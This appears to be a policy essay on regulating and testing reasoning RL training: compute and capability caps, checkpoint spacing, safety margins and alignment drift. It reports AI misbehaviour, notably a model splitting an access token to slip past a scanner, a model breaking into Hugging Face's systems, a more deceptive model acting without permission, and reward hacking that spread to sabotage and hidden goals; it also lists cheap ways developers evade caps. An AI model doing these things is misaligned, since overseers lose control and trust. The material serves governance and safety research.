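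Progress on the training measure itself is harder to forecast in RL than in pretraining, especially early in a run or after a change to the training recipe. There is no reliable way to forecast a specific dangerous ability at either stage. RL has one practical advantage, because developers choose its tasks and can measure progress on each one, whereas pretraining loss doesn't correspond to any particular task. A developer can use the training curve to decide when to run the next evaluation, but the evaluation has to test for the dangerous ability directly.

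## Which quantity to limit

Choosing the quantity that triggers a gate was fairly easy while pretraining drove most progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could tell which companies were scaling up by tracking their chips and electricity, and could roughly predict from scaling laws what a larger run would produce. Neither works as well for reasoning RL, which can change a model a great deal with little compute and is harder to forecast. Perplexity can't replace compute, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

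Four tests help in comparing the alternatives:

- The developer can know the value before the run starts, early enough for someone to refuse permission.
- An outsider can verify the value without taking the developer's word for it.
- The quantity tracks the risk, so a higher value usually means a more dangerous model.
- The limit is costly to evade. A developer can't cheaply stay under it and gain the same capability anyway.

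### RL FLOP and GPU-hours

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that need oversight. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify.

A developer would measure RL compute by counting tokens. It can't know the total in advance, because it limits the length of answers but doesn't know how long they will be. R1-Zero's length limits would have allowed five to ten times as much compute as the run probably used. This is a small problem for a compute cap, since the developer can count tokens during the run and stop at the cap.

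Verification is harder for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Generating rollouts is the same computation as answering customers, so an inspector who sees only that chips are running a model can't easily tell whether the model is being trained.

The number of FLOP used in RL is also a weak indicator of risk. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the amount of pretraining changes the later RL curve, so the same RL compute achieves more on one base model than on another. A developer could also evade a cap on RL compute by distilling from a model that has already been through RL.

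GPU-hours are easier to check, using data-centre logs, rental invoices and electricity use. But the amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 on the much faster GB200. Regulators could correct for this by converting to hours on a standard chip.

They can't correct as easily for how much of the chips' capacity is used. A developer that raised its use from about 3% of peak capacity, roughly R1-Zero's level, to 9% could do three times as much training in the same number of GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues made their runs more efficient partly by using PipelineRL, a set-up that reduces idle time.

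### Environments, verifiers and task length

A regulator could instead limit what the model practises. Before the run, the developer would submit a list of environments with their tools, tasks and verifiers, and auditors could compare the list with the training logs.

The number of environments is a poor measure of risk. One environment can hold a single task or a hundred thousand, and a developer could combine many environments into one to stay under a cap. New environments are also becoming easier to make. According to Epoch AI, the developers of the open model Kimi K2 used other models to generate whole environments, including the tools, tasks and grading rules.

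The kind of environment is more informative, because training mostly improves the skills the model practises. But if a rule banned environments in which the model breaks into networks, a developer could still train it to find memory errors in source code, write inputs that crash a program, and administer a network, all of which have legitimate uses. The model might then combine these skills into an attack, much as Sun and colleagues' model combined simulation skills it had practised only separately.

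Verifiers differ in strength (how rarely they make mistakes) and scope (the range of tasks they can score). Auditors could measure both by running a verifier on expert-graded answers from many subjects. It makes more sense to limit scope than strength, for example by forbidding verifiers that check whether an attack works. Capping strength would be a mistake because a model trained with a weak verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's gaps, so the rule should set a minimum strength instead.

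A limit on scope is easy to apply to a program that compares two numbers, but harder to apply to a general grader. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier" and reward models. Even a simple verifier can have more than one use. A program that checks whether the model has read a certain file could score ordinary office work, or a break-in if the file is on a locked machine. A developer could therefore pass a review of its verifiers and still train a model to attack networks, unless the reviewers also looked at the environments.

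Another option is to cap the length of the training tasks, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person needs to complete them. The developer can time people on a sample of tasks before the run, and an outsider can repeat the measurement. Length is relevant to risk because a long attack requires reliability over many steps.

Longer tasks also take more training. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason* (2026) studied RL on logic problems that require different numbers of reasoning steps, and found that the training effort *T* grows with the depth *D* as

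$$T(D) = a\,D^{\gamma}$$

where *a* and γ depend on the kind of logic. If γ were 2, for example, problems twice as deep would need four times as much training. The relationship held whether the researchers measured effort in training steps, tokens or FLOP. They preferred steps, because deeper problems also have longer prompts and answers, which raise the other two counts. In such problems, then, a cap on RL compute already limits task length to some extent.

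A model can improve at long tasks without practising them. Suppose a developer trains only on five-step tasks and raises the success rate per step from 90% to 99%. If that reliability carries over to longer tasks and the steps are independent, the model's success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 61%, even though the developer has obeyed a strict limit on the length of training tasks.

### Effective compute

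A fixed cap in FLOP gets weaker as training methods improve. One high estimate of how fast this happens comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the least training compute any model had used to reach each score on a general capability index, and estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a year after a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP was set, it would permit a model that would originally have taken $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

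Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It multiplies the actual compute *C* by the efficiency of the recipe:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = m\,C, \qquad m = \frac{\text{compute the old recipe needs for a given score}}{\text{compute the new recipe needs for the same score}}$$

If a new recipe reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute, *m* is 4, and a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP counts as $4 \times 10^{24}$. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. If one of each combined fully, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would count as $2.4 \times 10^{25}$.

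The score is difficult to choose because the same training can produce very different gains on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early use of RLHF, which used about 0.31% of the original training compute. It improved instruction following by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. On some other language tests the equivalent increase was more than 130-fold, and on many more there was no improvement.

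Depending on the test, these multipliers give a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP an effective compute of more than $3.9 \times 10^{26}$, more than $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, or an unchanged $10^{23}$ FLOP. The first figure exceeds California's threshold, the second exceeds at least the EU's, and the third is far below both.

Epoch AI found a similar problem with reasoning models in 2025. Its estimates of the gain from early reasoning models ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, the estimated gain was four times higher on a mock version of the AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely improved on a creative-writing test or on GeoBench, in which the model guesses where someone took a photo. Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base, and in the Claude comparison about half of the gain came from longer thinking rather than training.

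Pretraining has a milder version of this problem. Researchers can compare two pretraining recipes by their loss on the same text, and a lower loss usually comes with better scores in many subjects. RL has no comparable shared measure, and its gains often concentrate in the subjects that developers reward.

RL recipes can also have different ceilings, such as the 0.52 and 0.61 that Khatri and colleagues found without and with their 32-bit fix. Suppose both recipes follow the sigmoid law with *B* = 1, the same starting pass rate and the same midpoint. The multiplier at a pass rate *R* is then

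$$m(R) = \frac{0.61 - R}{0.52 - R}$$

| Pass rate at which we compare the recipes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier *m* | 1.75 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 10 | no finite value |

The old recipe never reaches a score of 0.52, so no amount of compute lets it match the new one above that score. The multiplier therefore depends on the score at which a regulator compares the recipes, even on a single set of problems.

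Before a large run, a developer can estimate effective compute only from smaller runs, which may be misleading. To check the estimate, an outsider would need both recipes, which companies usually keep secret, and enough chips to run them. A developer that chooses the benchmark can evade the limit with almost no effort. For example, if a recipe is four times as efficient on intrusion tasks, the developer could calculate the multiplier on a general-knowledge test instead and report a value close to 1.

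### Measured capability

All of these quantities are proxies for what the model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, would prefer to limit capability directly. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

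A capability limit would therefore rely on tests of saved versions of the model during the run. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the tests. But METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed level of spending is less useful when scores keep rising as spending increases. A developer could stay under the limit by testing the model with 10,000 tokens per problem and then using it with a million.

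The developer might also avoid looking for dangerous abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that a legal trigger based on dangerous properties gives companies a reason not to investigate those properties. Regulators could reduce this incentive by specifying the tests and thinking budgets in advance and having outsiders run the tests.

### Equal compute, different tasks

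Suppose two developers start from the same base model and each use $10^{23}$ FLOP for RL. One trains the model on school mathematics. The other trains it to break into simulated company networks, with a verifier that checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden file.

A FLOP cap doesn't distinguish a run that trains a model on mathematics from one that uses the same compute to train it on network intrusion. The intrusion run may use more GPU-hours because its chips sometimes wait for the simulated networks to respond, but the waiting doesn't affect the danger. A limit on task length would probably restrict the intrusion run more, but it would also restrict long mathematical proofs. The list of environments and verifiers shows the relevant difference before training, and a test of intrusion ability shows it afterwards.

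A regulator could therefore set compute budgets by subject, such as $10^{23}$ FLOP for mathematics and $10^{21}$ FLOP for network intrusion, and require a test whenever a developer has used one up. Developers would need to log compute by environment in runs that mix subjects. In a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, intrusion tasks that took 5% of the compute would use $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 50 times their budget. The larger mathematics budget reflects a judgement that mathematics is probably less risky, but Cheng and colleagues found that training on it can raise or lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks.

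### A model merged from specialists

Suppose a developer makes five copies of a base model pretrained with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It trains each copy in a different field (programming, finding software flaws, network administration, planning or persuasion), using a separate RL run of $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. It then merges the five specialists, for example by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. The merged model may lose some of each specialist's skill, but it may also have a combination of skills that no single specialist had.

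If the cap is $10^{23}$ FLOP per RL run, every run is legal, although the merged model contains the results of $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of RL. Its total compute depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Total for the merged model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Count only one specialist and its base | $3.08 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Count the base once and add all five RL runs | $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Add the full totals of all five specialists | $1.54 \times 10^{25}$ |

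Adding the full totals would put the merged model over the EU threshold by counting the same pretraining five times. Counting the base once and adding every RL run is more sensible, but that requires a record of the model's ancestry.

The developer could also leave the specialists separate and have a program send each part of a task to the right one. Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also describe a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model alone could miss the risk of using them together, so a capability limit has to cover the whole system.

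### A separate cap on post-training

Existing laws mostly add RL compute to the pretraining total, where a small RL stage makes little difference. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cap post-training separately, prohibiting training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors. These thresholds are Scher and colleagues' best guesses, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

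The lower cap is mainly for models that developers trained before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but might be able to prevent large modifications to them.

The definitions close some loopholes. Any further training of an older model counts as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the lower cap by calling it continued pretraining. Developers must count the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the count.

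The boundary between the stages is easier to exploit for new models, because the draft's definition of pretraining includes RL that comes before any adaptation to particular tasks. A developer might present a broad RL run as part of pretraining and claim the higher cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

A separate cap on post-training compute is much more sensitive to the RL stage than a threshold on total compute. For example, an RL run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on a model pretrained with ten times as much compute adds only 10% to the total counted under EU law, but it is five times the draft treaty's post-training cap.

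Even so, the cap alone would not have stopped R1-Zero. Its RL stage probably used less than a sixth of the permitted compute, an amount close to the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which inspections would begin. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the cap with other controls. Above the inspection threshold, developers may use only approved training techniques and must give inspectors the training code and data before starting. The treaty's technical body could also halt a run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour.

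### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that it is becoming too unclear how to count training compute. For example, should a developer count a failed run twice if it restarts from a checkpoint? Should it count the compute used on an experimental technique that achieved nothing? If a model keeps learning from its users after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute?

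Regulators could check a company's spending in its accounts, and they would not need to decide how to count a merged model. But spending is only loosely related to the danger of a particular run. A small company could take an open model and spend $50 million on RL for network intrusion while staying far below the threshold. Spending also only identifies which companies to regulate, and regulators couldn't use it to decide when a run should stop.

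AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring developers to reduce the share of their compute they use to develop frontier models. They could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. The authors think an alternative based on risk assessment would be ideal if implemented well, but they worry that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the subjective judgements it requires. Compute shares are also difficult to verify with RL, because a company could record rollout generation as customer service. Inspectors would have to trace whether the outputs were later used to update a model's weights.

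A 2026 article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal courts. Officials in the US executive branch are considering such a body. It could write detailed rules for counting RL compute and revise them as methods change. Critics of this approach fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling.

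### Combining the limits

| Quantity | Known before the run? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it track risk? | A way around it, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL FLOP | Only an upper bound | Yes, with detailed records | Weakly | Distil from an RL-trained teacher; cheap if one is available |
| GPU-hours | Yes | Yes, fairly easily | Weakly | Keep the chips busier; takes engineering work |
| Number of environments | Yes | Yes, with training logs | Hardly at all | Bundle many into one; almost free |
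| Kind of environment | Yes, if the list is fixed | Yes, with code and logs | Fairly well | Train the component skills separately; may not work |
| Verifier scope | Yes for simple programs, less so for general graders | Yes, with access | Fairly well | Use a harmless-looking check in an intrusion task; cheap |
| Task length | Yes | Yes, on a sample | Partly | Improve reliability on short tasks; may not carry over |
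| Effective compute | Only an estimate from smaller runs | With difficulty | Depends on the benchmark | Choose a benchmark that shows little gain; almost free |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Best | Test with a small thinking budget; almost free |
| Company spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Loosely | Start from an open model; cheap |

These evasions work against limits on different quantities, so a combination of limits is harder to evade than any one of them. Distillation gets around a cap on RL FLOP, but a good capability test still detects what the student model has learned. A weak test can miss a dangerous ability, but the developer is still limited to the environments that inspectors approved.

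Under a workable gate, regulators could approve the environments and verifiers together, allow a fixed amount of RL compute, and require capability tests when the developer has used that amount or wants to change the approved environments or verifiers. Developers should report both FLOP and GPU-hours, since multiplying GPU-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper bound on the FLOP. Effective compute is too easy to manipulate to serve as the cap, but regulators could use estimates of it to decide how quickly to lower the allowance as training recipes improve.

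Reviewing the environments would be the most expensive part. A leading developer may use thousands of them, many generated by other models, and a short description may not reveal what a model learns from a task. Inspectors would probably have to read a random sample and look more closely at environments that involve computer networks, biology or AI research.

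## Where to place checkpoints in a run

If a gate allows a fixed amount of RL compute between capability tests, the developer needs a rule for setting that amount. A model may gain a dangerous ability long before the next test if the amount is too large, but if it is too small, the developer keeps interrupting an expensive run for tests that show nothing new.

The developer chooses the spacing between checkpoints before the run starts. At each checkpoint, it saves the model and tries to get the best performance it can from it, using good tools, a large thinking budget and, where refusals could hide an ability, a version trained not to refuse. It then compares the score with a warning level set below the score that would count as dangerous. If the score is below the warning level, training continues to the next checkpoint. If the score is rising faster than expected, the developer slows down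 and tests more often. If the score has passed the warning level, training stops until the safeguards for a more dangerous model are ready.

### How many tests a run needs

It makes sense to space tests by multiples of compute, because RL gains depend more on the multiple than on the amount added. Under the log-linear law, for example, every doubling adds the same number of points. If *s* is the multiple between tests, the number of tests after the starting point is

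$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log(C_{\text{end}}/C_{\text{start}})}{\log s} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A run that goes from $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP of RL multiplies its compute by 100. Six doublings multiply it by only 64, so testing at every doubling takes seven tests, with the last at the end of the run. Three quadruplings also give 64, so testing at every quadrupling takes four.

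| Multiple between tests | Tests needed | Most RL compute between two tests (FLOP) | Largest share of the total gain between two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 64% |

The last column assumes that the training curve follows the sigmoid law. The gain between two tests is largest when the curve's midpoint falls halfway between them on a logarithmic axis. Its share of the total gain is then

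$$\frac{s^{B/2} - 1}{s^{B/2} + 1}$$

The table uses *B* = 1.7, the steepness that Khatri and colleagues found for their longest run. With four tests, more than half of the model's total gain could come between two consecutive tests. Adding three tests reduces that to less than a third.

The starting point matters as much as the multiple. The rule has to set the first checkpoint after RL begins at a fixed amount of RL compute, because that compute starts at zero and multiplying zero gives only zero. R1-Zero's whole RL stage probably took around $10^{22}$ FLOP, so a schedule that began at $10^{23}$ would have missed it. If the first checkpoint came at $10^{21}$ FLOP, reaching $10^{25}$ would take another 14 tests at every doubling or 7 at every quadrupling. The developer also needs a test before RL begins, as a baseline.

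When the recipe is stable, forecasts of the pass rate are fairly accurate over the next doubling of compute, so testing at each doubling is a reasonable default. A change of recipe calls for an extra test. If DeepSeek had tested R1-Zero at each doubling of training steps, counting back from the end, the last two tests would have come at steps 5,200 and 10,400. DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200, so the resulting jump in accuracy would have shown up only in the test at the end of the run. An extra test shortly after the change would have caught it early.

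### How far below the danger level to stop

The safety margin has to cover the largest gain the developer expects between two tests, any further gain while evaluators are still working, and the amount by which the test may understate what the model can do.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of network-intrusion tasks. At earlier checkpoints, the score rose by up to 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute. At that rate, doubling the compute could add about 9 points. Compute grows by another 25% during the evaluation, which could add about 3 more. The developer also thinks a skilled attacker might get 8 points more out of the model than the developer's testers did. Together these make a margin of 20 points, so the warning level is 30%.

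If the developer tested only at every quadrupling, the first gain would be 18 points instead of 9, and the warning level would fall to 21%. Wider spacing requires fewer tests, but the developer has to stop at a lower level of ability.

The slope may also be steeper than expected. If the score starts rising by 60 points per tenfold increase in compute, one doubling adds 18 points, which is nearly the whole margin. To keep the gain between tests at 9 points, the developer would have to test each time compute grew by a factor of $10^{9/60}$, or about 1.4.

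The slope should come from tests of the dangerous ability itself, since the training curve may rise at a different rate. Even then, the margin works only if the ability improves fairly steadily. No practical margin covers a jump like the one in the Manufactoria experiment, so testers also need to look for partial success on the hardest tasks.

### The rules of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) set out a full version of this procedure in the first edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The testing was meant to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real threshold. With tests a fourfold increase apart, this buffer left room for compute to grow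 by another 50% (6 / 4 = 1.5) while evaluators worked.

If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones proved too conservative. If the model was close to the threshold, Anthropic would keep training paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

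OpenAI chose a closer spacing in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, planning to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind, in its framework of May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the closer spacing because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Some other ability might therefore change the risk over a threefold increase or less, between two of Anthropic's tests. That example comes from pretraining, but the sudden gains in small RL experiments also support closer spacing.

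Anthropic had trouble keeping to its rule. In October 2024, it reported finishing its latest tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict the size of a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who had worked on the update said that the tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but that this didn't matter because the models were far enough from the thresholds; this reasoning wouldn't apply to a developer close to a threshold.

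The fourfold rule also works poorly for reasoning RL. If pretraining took $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the RL stage would need $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, three times as much, to quadruple the total. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but Anthropic's example of how to measure it was loss on a test set, which misses most of what RL adds. The three-month rule would have been more useful for RL. Anthropic also counted a model as dangerous if post-training for less than 1% of the training cost could make it dangerous. R1-Zero's RL stage took about 4% of V3's pretraining GPU-hours, so the 1% allowance would have been too small to cover it.

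### What developers and the EU require now

In the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ties most testing to deployment and no longer relies on a compute multiple, but says it will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it runs automated tests frequently and uses slower expert studies to check those tests.

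OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, allows risk assessment at any point in a model's life, including development. OpenAI also adds safety margins, and has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test result, but the test still has to happen at the right time. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and applying tougher safeguards when scaling up post-training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

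Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the fourfold increase as a trigger for a comprehensive assessment, alongside the six-month interval. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across all its deployed models. A report on deployed models doesn't specify when to test a model halfway through an RL run. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is weaker than a commitment to test at a known point.

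In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or the model's tools and permissions. They must describe and justify their choice in the safety framework they give to the AI Office. Signatories must complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, as the timeline in Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* shows. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, they then reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

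The list of possible triggers suits RL well, because a developer can name the start of the RL stage, a doubling of RL compute and the addition of computer tools as separate trigger points. But the Code lets the developer decide how far apart to space them. A signatory could choose tenfold increases in total compute, which might never trigger a test during RL, and the AI Office would have to notice the gap.

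### What counts as one run

A multiple of compute is meaningful only if everyone agrees where the count starts. A developer may return to an earlier checkpoint after a failure, train several versions from the same checkpoint, or use one pretrained model for a series of releases. For instance, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use the same base model for more RL runs. If the count restarts whenever a developer declares a new run, the developer can avoid the next test by stopping early and calling the continuation a new run.

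The count should therefore follow the weights. For each model, the developer adds up all the RL compute in that model's own history and compares the sum with its value at the last full test. If a run fails at $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and restarts from a checkpoint saved at $6 \times 10^{23}$, the count goes back to $6 \times 10^{23}$, because the discarded training is no longer in the weights. (A legal threshold on total compute might still count it.)

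Testing costs more when a run branches. Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint at $10^{24}$ FLOP and then trains five versions from it with different environments. Each version needs its own test at $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, since results for the one trained on mathematics are weak evidence about the one trained on computer networks. The developer could run cheap automated tests on all five and save the slow expert tests for versions that score high or were trained on riskier tasks.

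Following the weights is not enough when a developer trains a base model again for each release. The new version's RL history begins at zero, but it may have a much better recipe and may learn from the previous version's outputs, so it could overtake its predecessor long before it has used as much RL compute. A developer should therefore test when the RL compute in a model's history doubles, when the environments, verifiers or length limits change substantially, or when three months have passed, whichever comes first.

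### Testing a model that is still changing

RL training can progress faster than evaluators can test the model. R1-Zero's run took about 198 hours, so the last doubling of training time took about four days. A two-week study by outside experts would have lasted longer than the run.

The margin has to be larger if training continues during a test. At a steady pace, a run that has lasted *t* days multiplies its compute by 1 + *e*/*t* during an evaluation of *e* days. A 14-day evaluation that starts on day 4 allows compute to grow 4.5-fold before the results arrive. If the previous test was one doubling of compute earlier, the margin has to cover a ninefold increase. Late in a long run, the growth is much smaller. The same evaluation starting on day 100 allows compute to grow by only 14%. Pausing for a slow evaluation is therefore least disruptive early on, when the chips have the least to do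 before the next checkpoint and can work on something else.

Outside evaluators may need longer still. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to material that includes training checkpoints. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That gives the team time to investigate whether the training encourages models to work against their developers, but it is too long to wait for a decision on each checkpoint. Between tests, developers can monitor the rollouts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across RL steps and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

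A checkpoint from the middle of a run may also do badly on a test because of problems that disappear later, such as mixing languages in its reasoning, as R1-Zero did, failing to use a tool correctly or stopping before it has finished. Anthropic recognised in 2023 that models lack some of their abilities until they have gone through every stage of fine-tuning, and planned to fine-tune them briefly before each mid-training test. A developer can use an earlier model to check how well brief fine-tuning works. If one of that model's checkpoints scored 20% after brief fine-tuning and 32% after all the remaining stages except further RL, testers have reason to add about 12 percentage points to similar results for the new model.

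Later checkpoints are also more likely to recognise a test. A model that misbehaves less than it did at the previous checkpoint may have improved, or it may have learned what evaluators are looking for. Developers should therefore measure how often the model recognises tests at each checkpoint. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking this and setting levels that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI has also found that models can easily identify environments that seemed realistic to an earlier generation, so test designers have to keep updating their tasks.

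### Approving scale in steps

A developer can also examine a smaller run before approving each increase in scale. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Help Net Security, it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This gives the developer evidence earlier than testing only at checkpoints in the large run would, before it has invested so much that it is reluctant to abandon the run.

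Smaller runs use extra compute if the developer starts over each time. If every run is *s* times larger than the one before, all the earlier runs together use at most 1/(*s* − 1) as much compute as the final one. That is nearly as much as the final run if each run is twice as large as the last, up to a third as much if each is four times as large, and about 11% if each is ten times as large. Continuing the same run from its last checkpoint avoids this extra compute, but then the developer can't study how a larger batch or a different length limit affects the model from the start.

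This method can miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in the large run, because some behaviour depends on ability. A model that can't find a flaw in its sandbox can't exploit one, so its clean record is weak evidence that a stronger model would behave well. A new generation can also reverse earlier progress. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission.

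A small run can miss rare behaviour even if the model doesn't change with scale. Suppose the model tries to escape its environment once in every million rollouts. A run of 100,000 rollouts has only about a 10% chance of containing an attempt, while a run of 10 million would contain about ten. Watching the small run more closely won't help, because in most cases it contains no attempts. The developer would have to create situations that make an attempt more likely.

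Smaller steps reduce the risk but can't remove it, since some abilities may appear within a single doubling. The developer should therefore treat the start of each larger run as a new experiment and use its strictest containment. It can also have checkpoints from the run attack the sandbox, as OpenAI's guidelines suggest, so that engineers can close the gaps. Further training will make the model stronger than the checkpoint that tested the sandbox, so the developer has to repeat the attack as the run continues.

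## How alignment changes during reasoning training

An aligned model does what its developers and users intend, stays within the limits they set, and reports truthfully on what it has done. Researchers worry that RL can undermine alignment in four ways. A model that learns to cheat in training may begin to misbehave in situations unrelated to the cheating. It may stop refusing harmful requests. It may recognise tests more often, and behave differently when it does. Its written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its behaviour, making the model harder to monitor.

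These changes have different causes, and one can happen without the others. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to take other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. When a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so the reasoning was easy to monitor even though the behaviour was bad.

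### Cheating that spreads

The best-known experiment on reward hacking comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained the model with RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used in its own training and that were vulnerable to these cheats. One cheat made the program exit early with a code that the verifier counted as success.

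The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores on tests of other misconduct rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers had the model work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious goals behind a harmless answer about half the time.

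The proposed explanation is that the model learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding cheating strengthens the other misconduct too. The researchers tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%. This is good evidence for the explanation because the instruction changed what the cheating meant without reducing it.

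Preventing the cheating also worked, as did safety training on more varied situations. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts was less effective, because the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on a computer.

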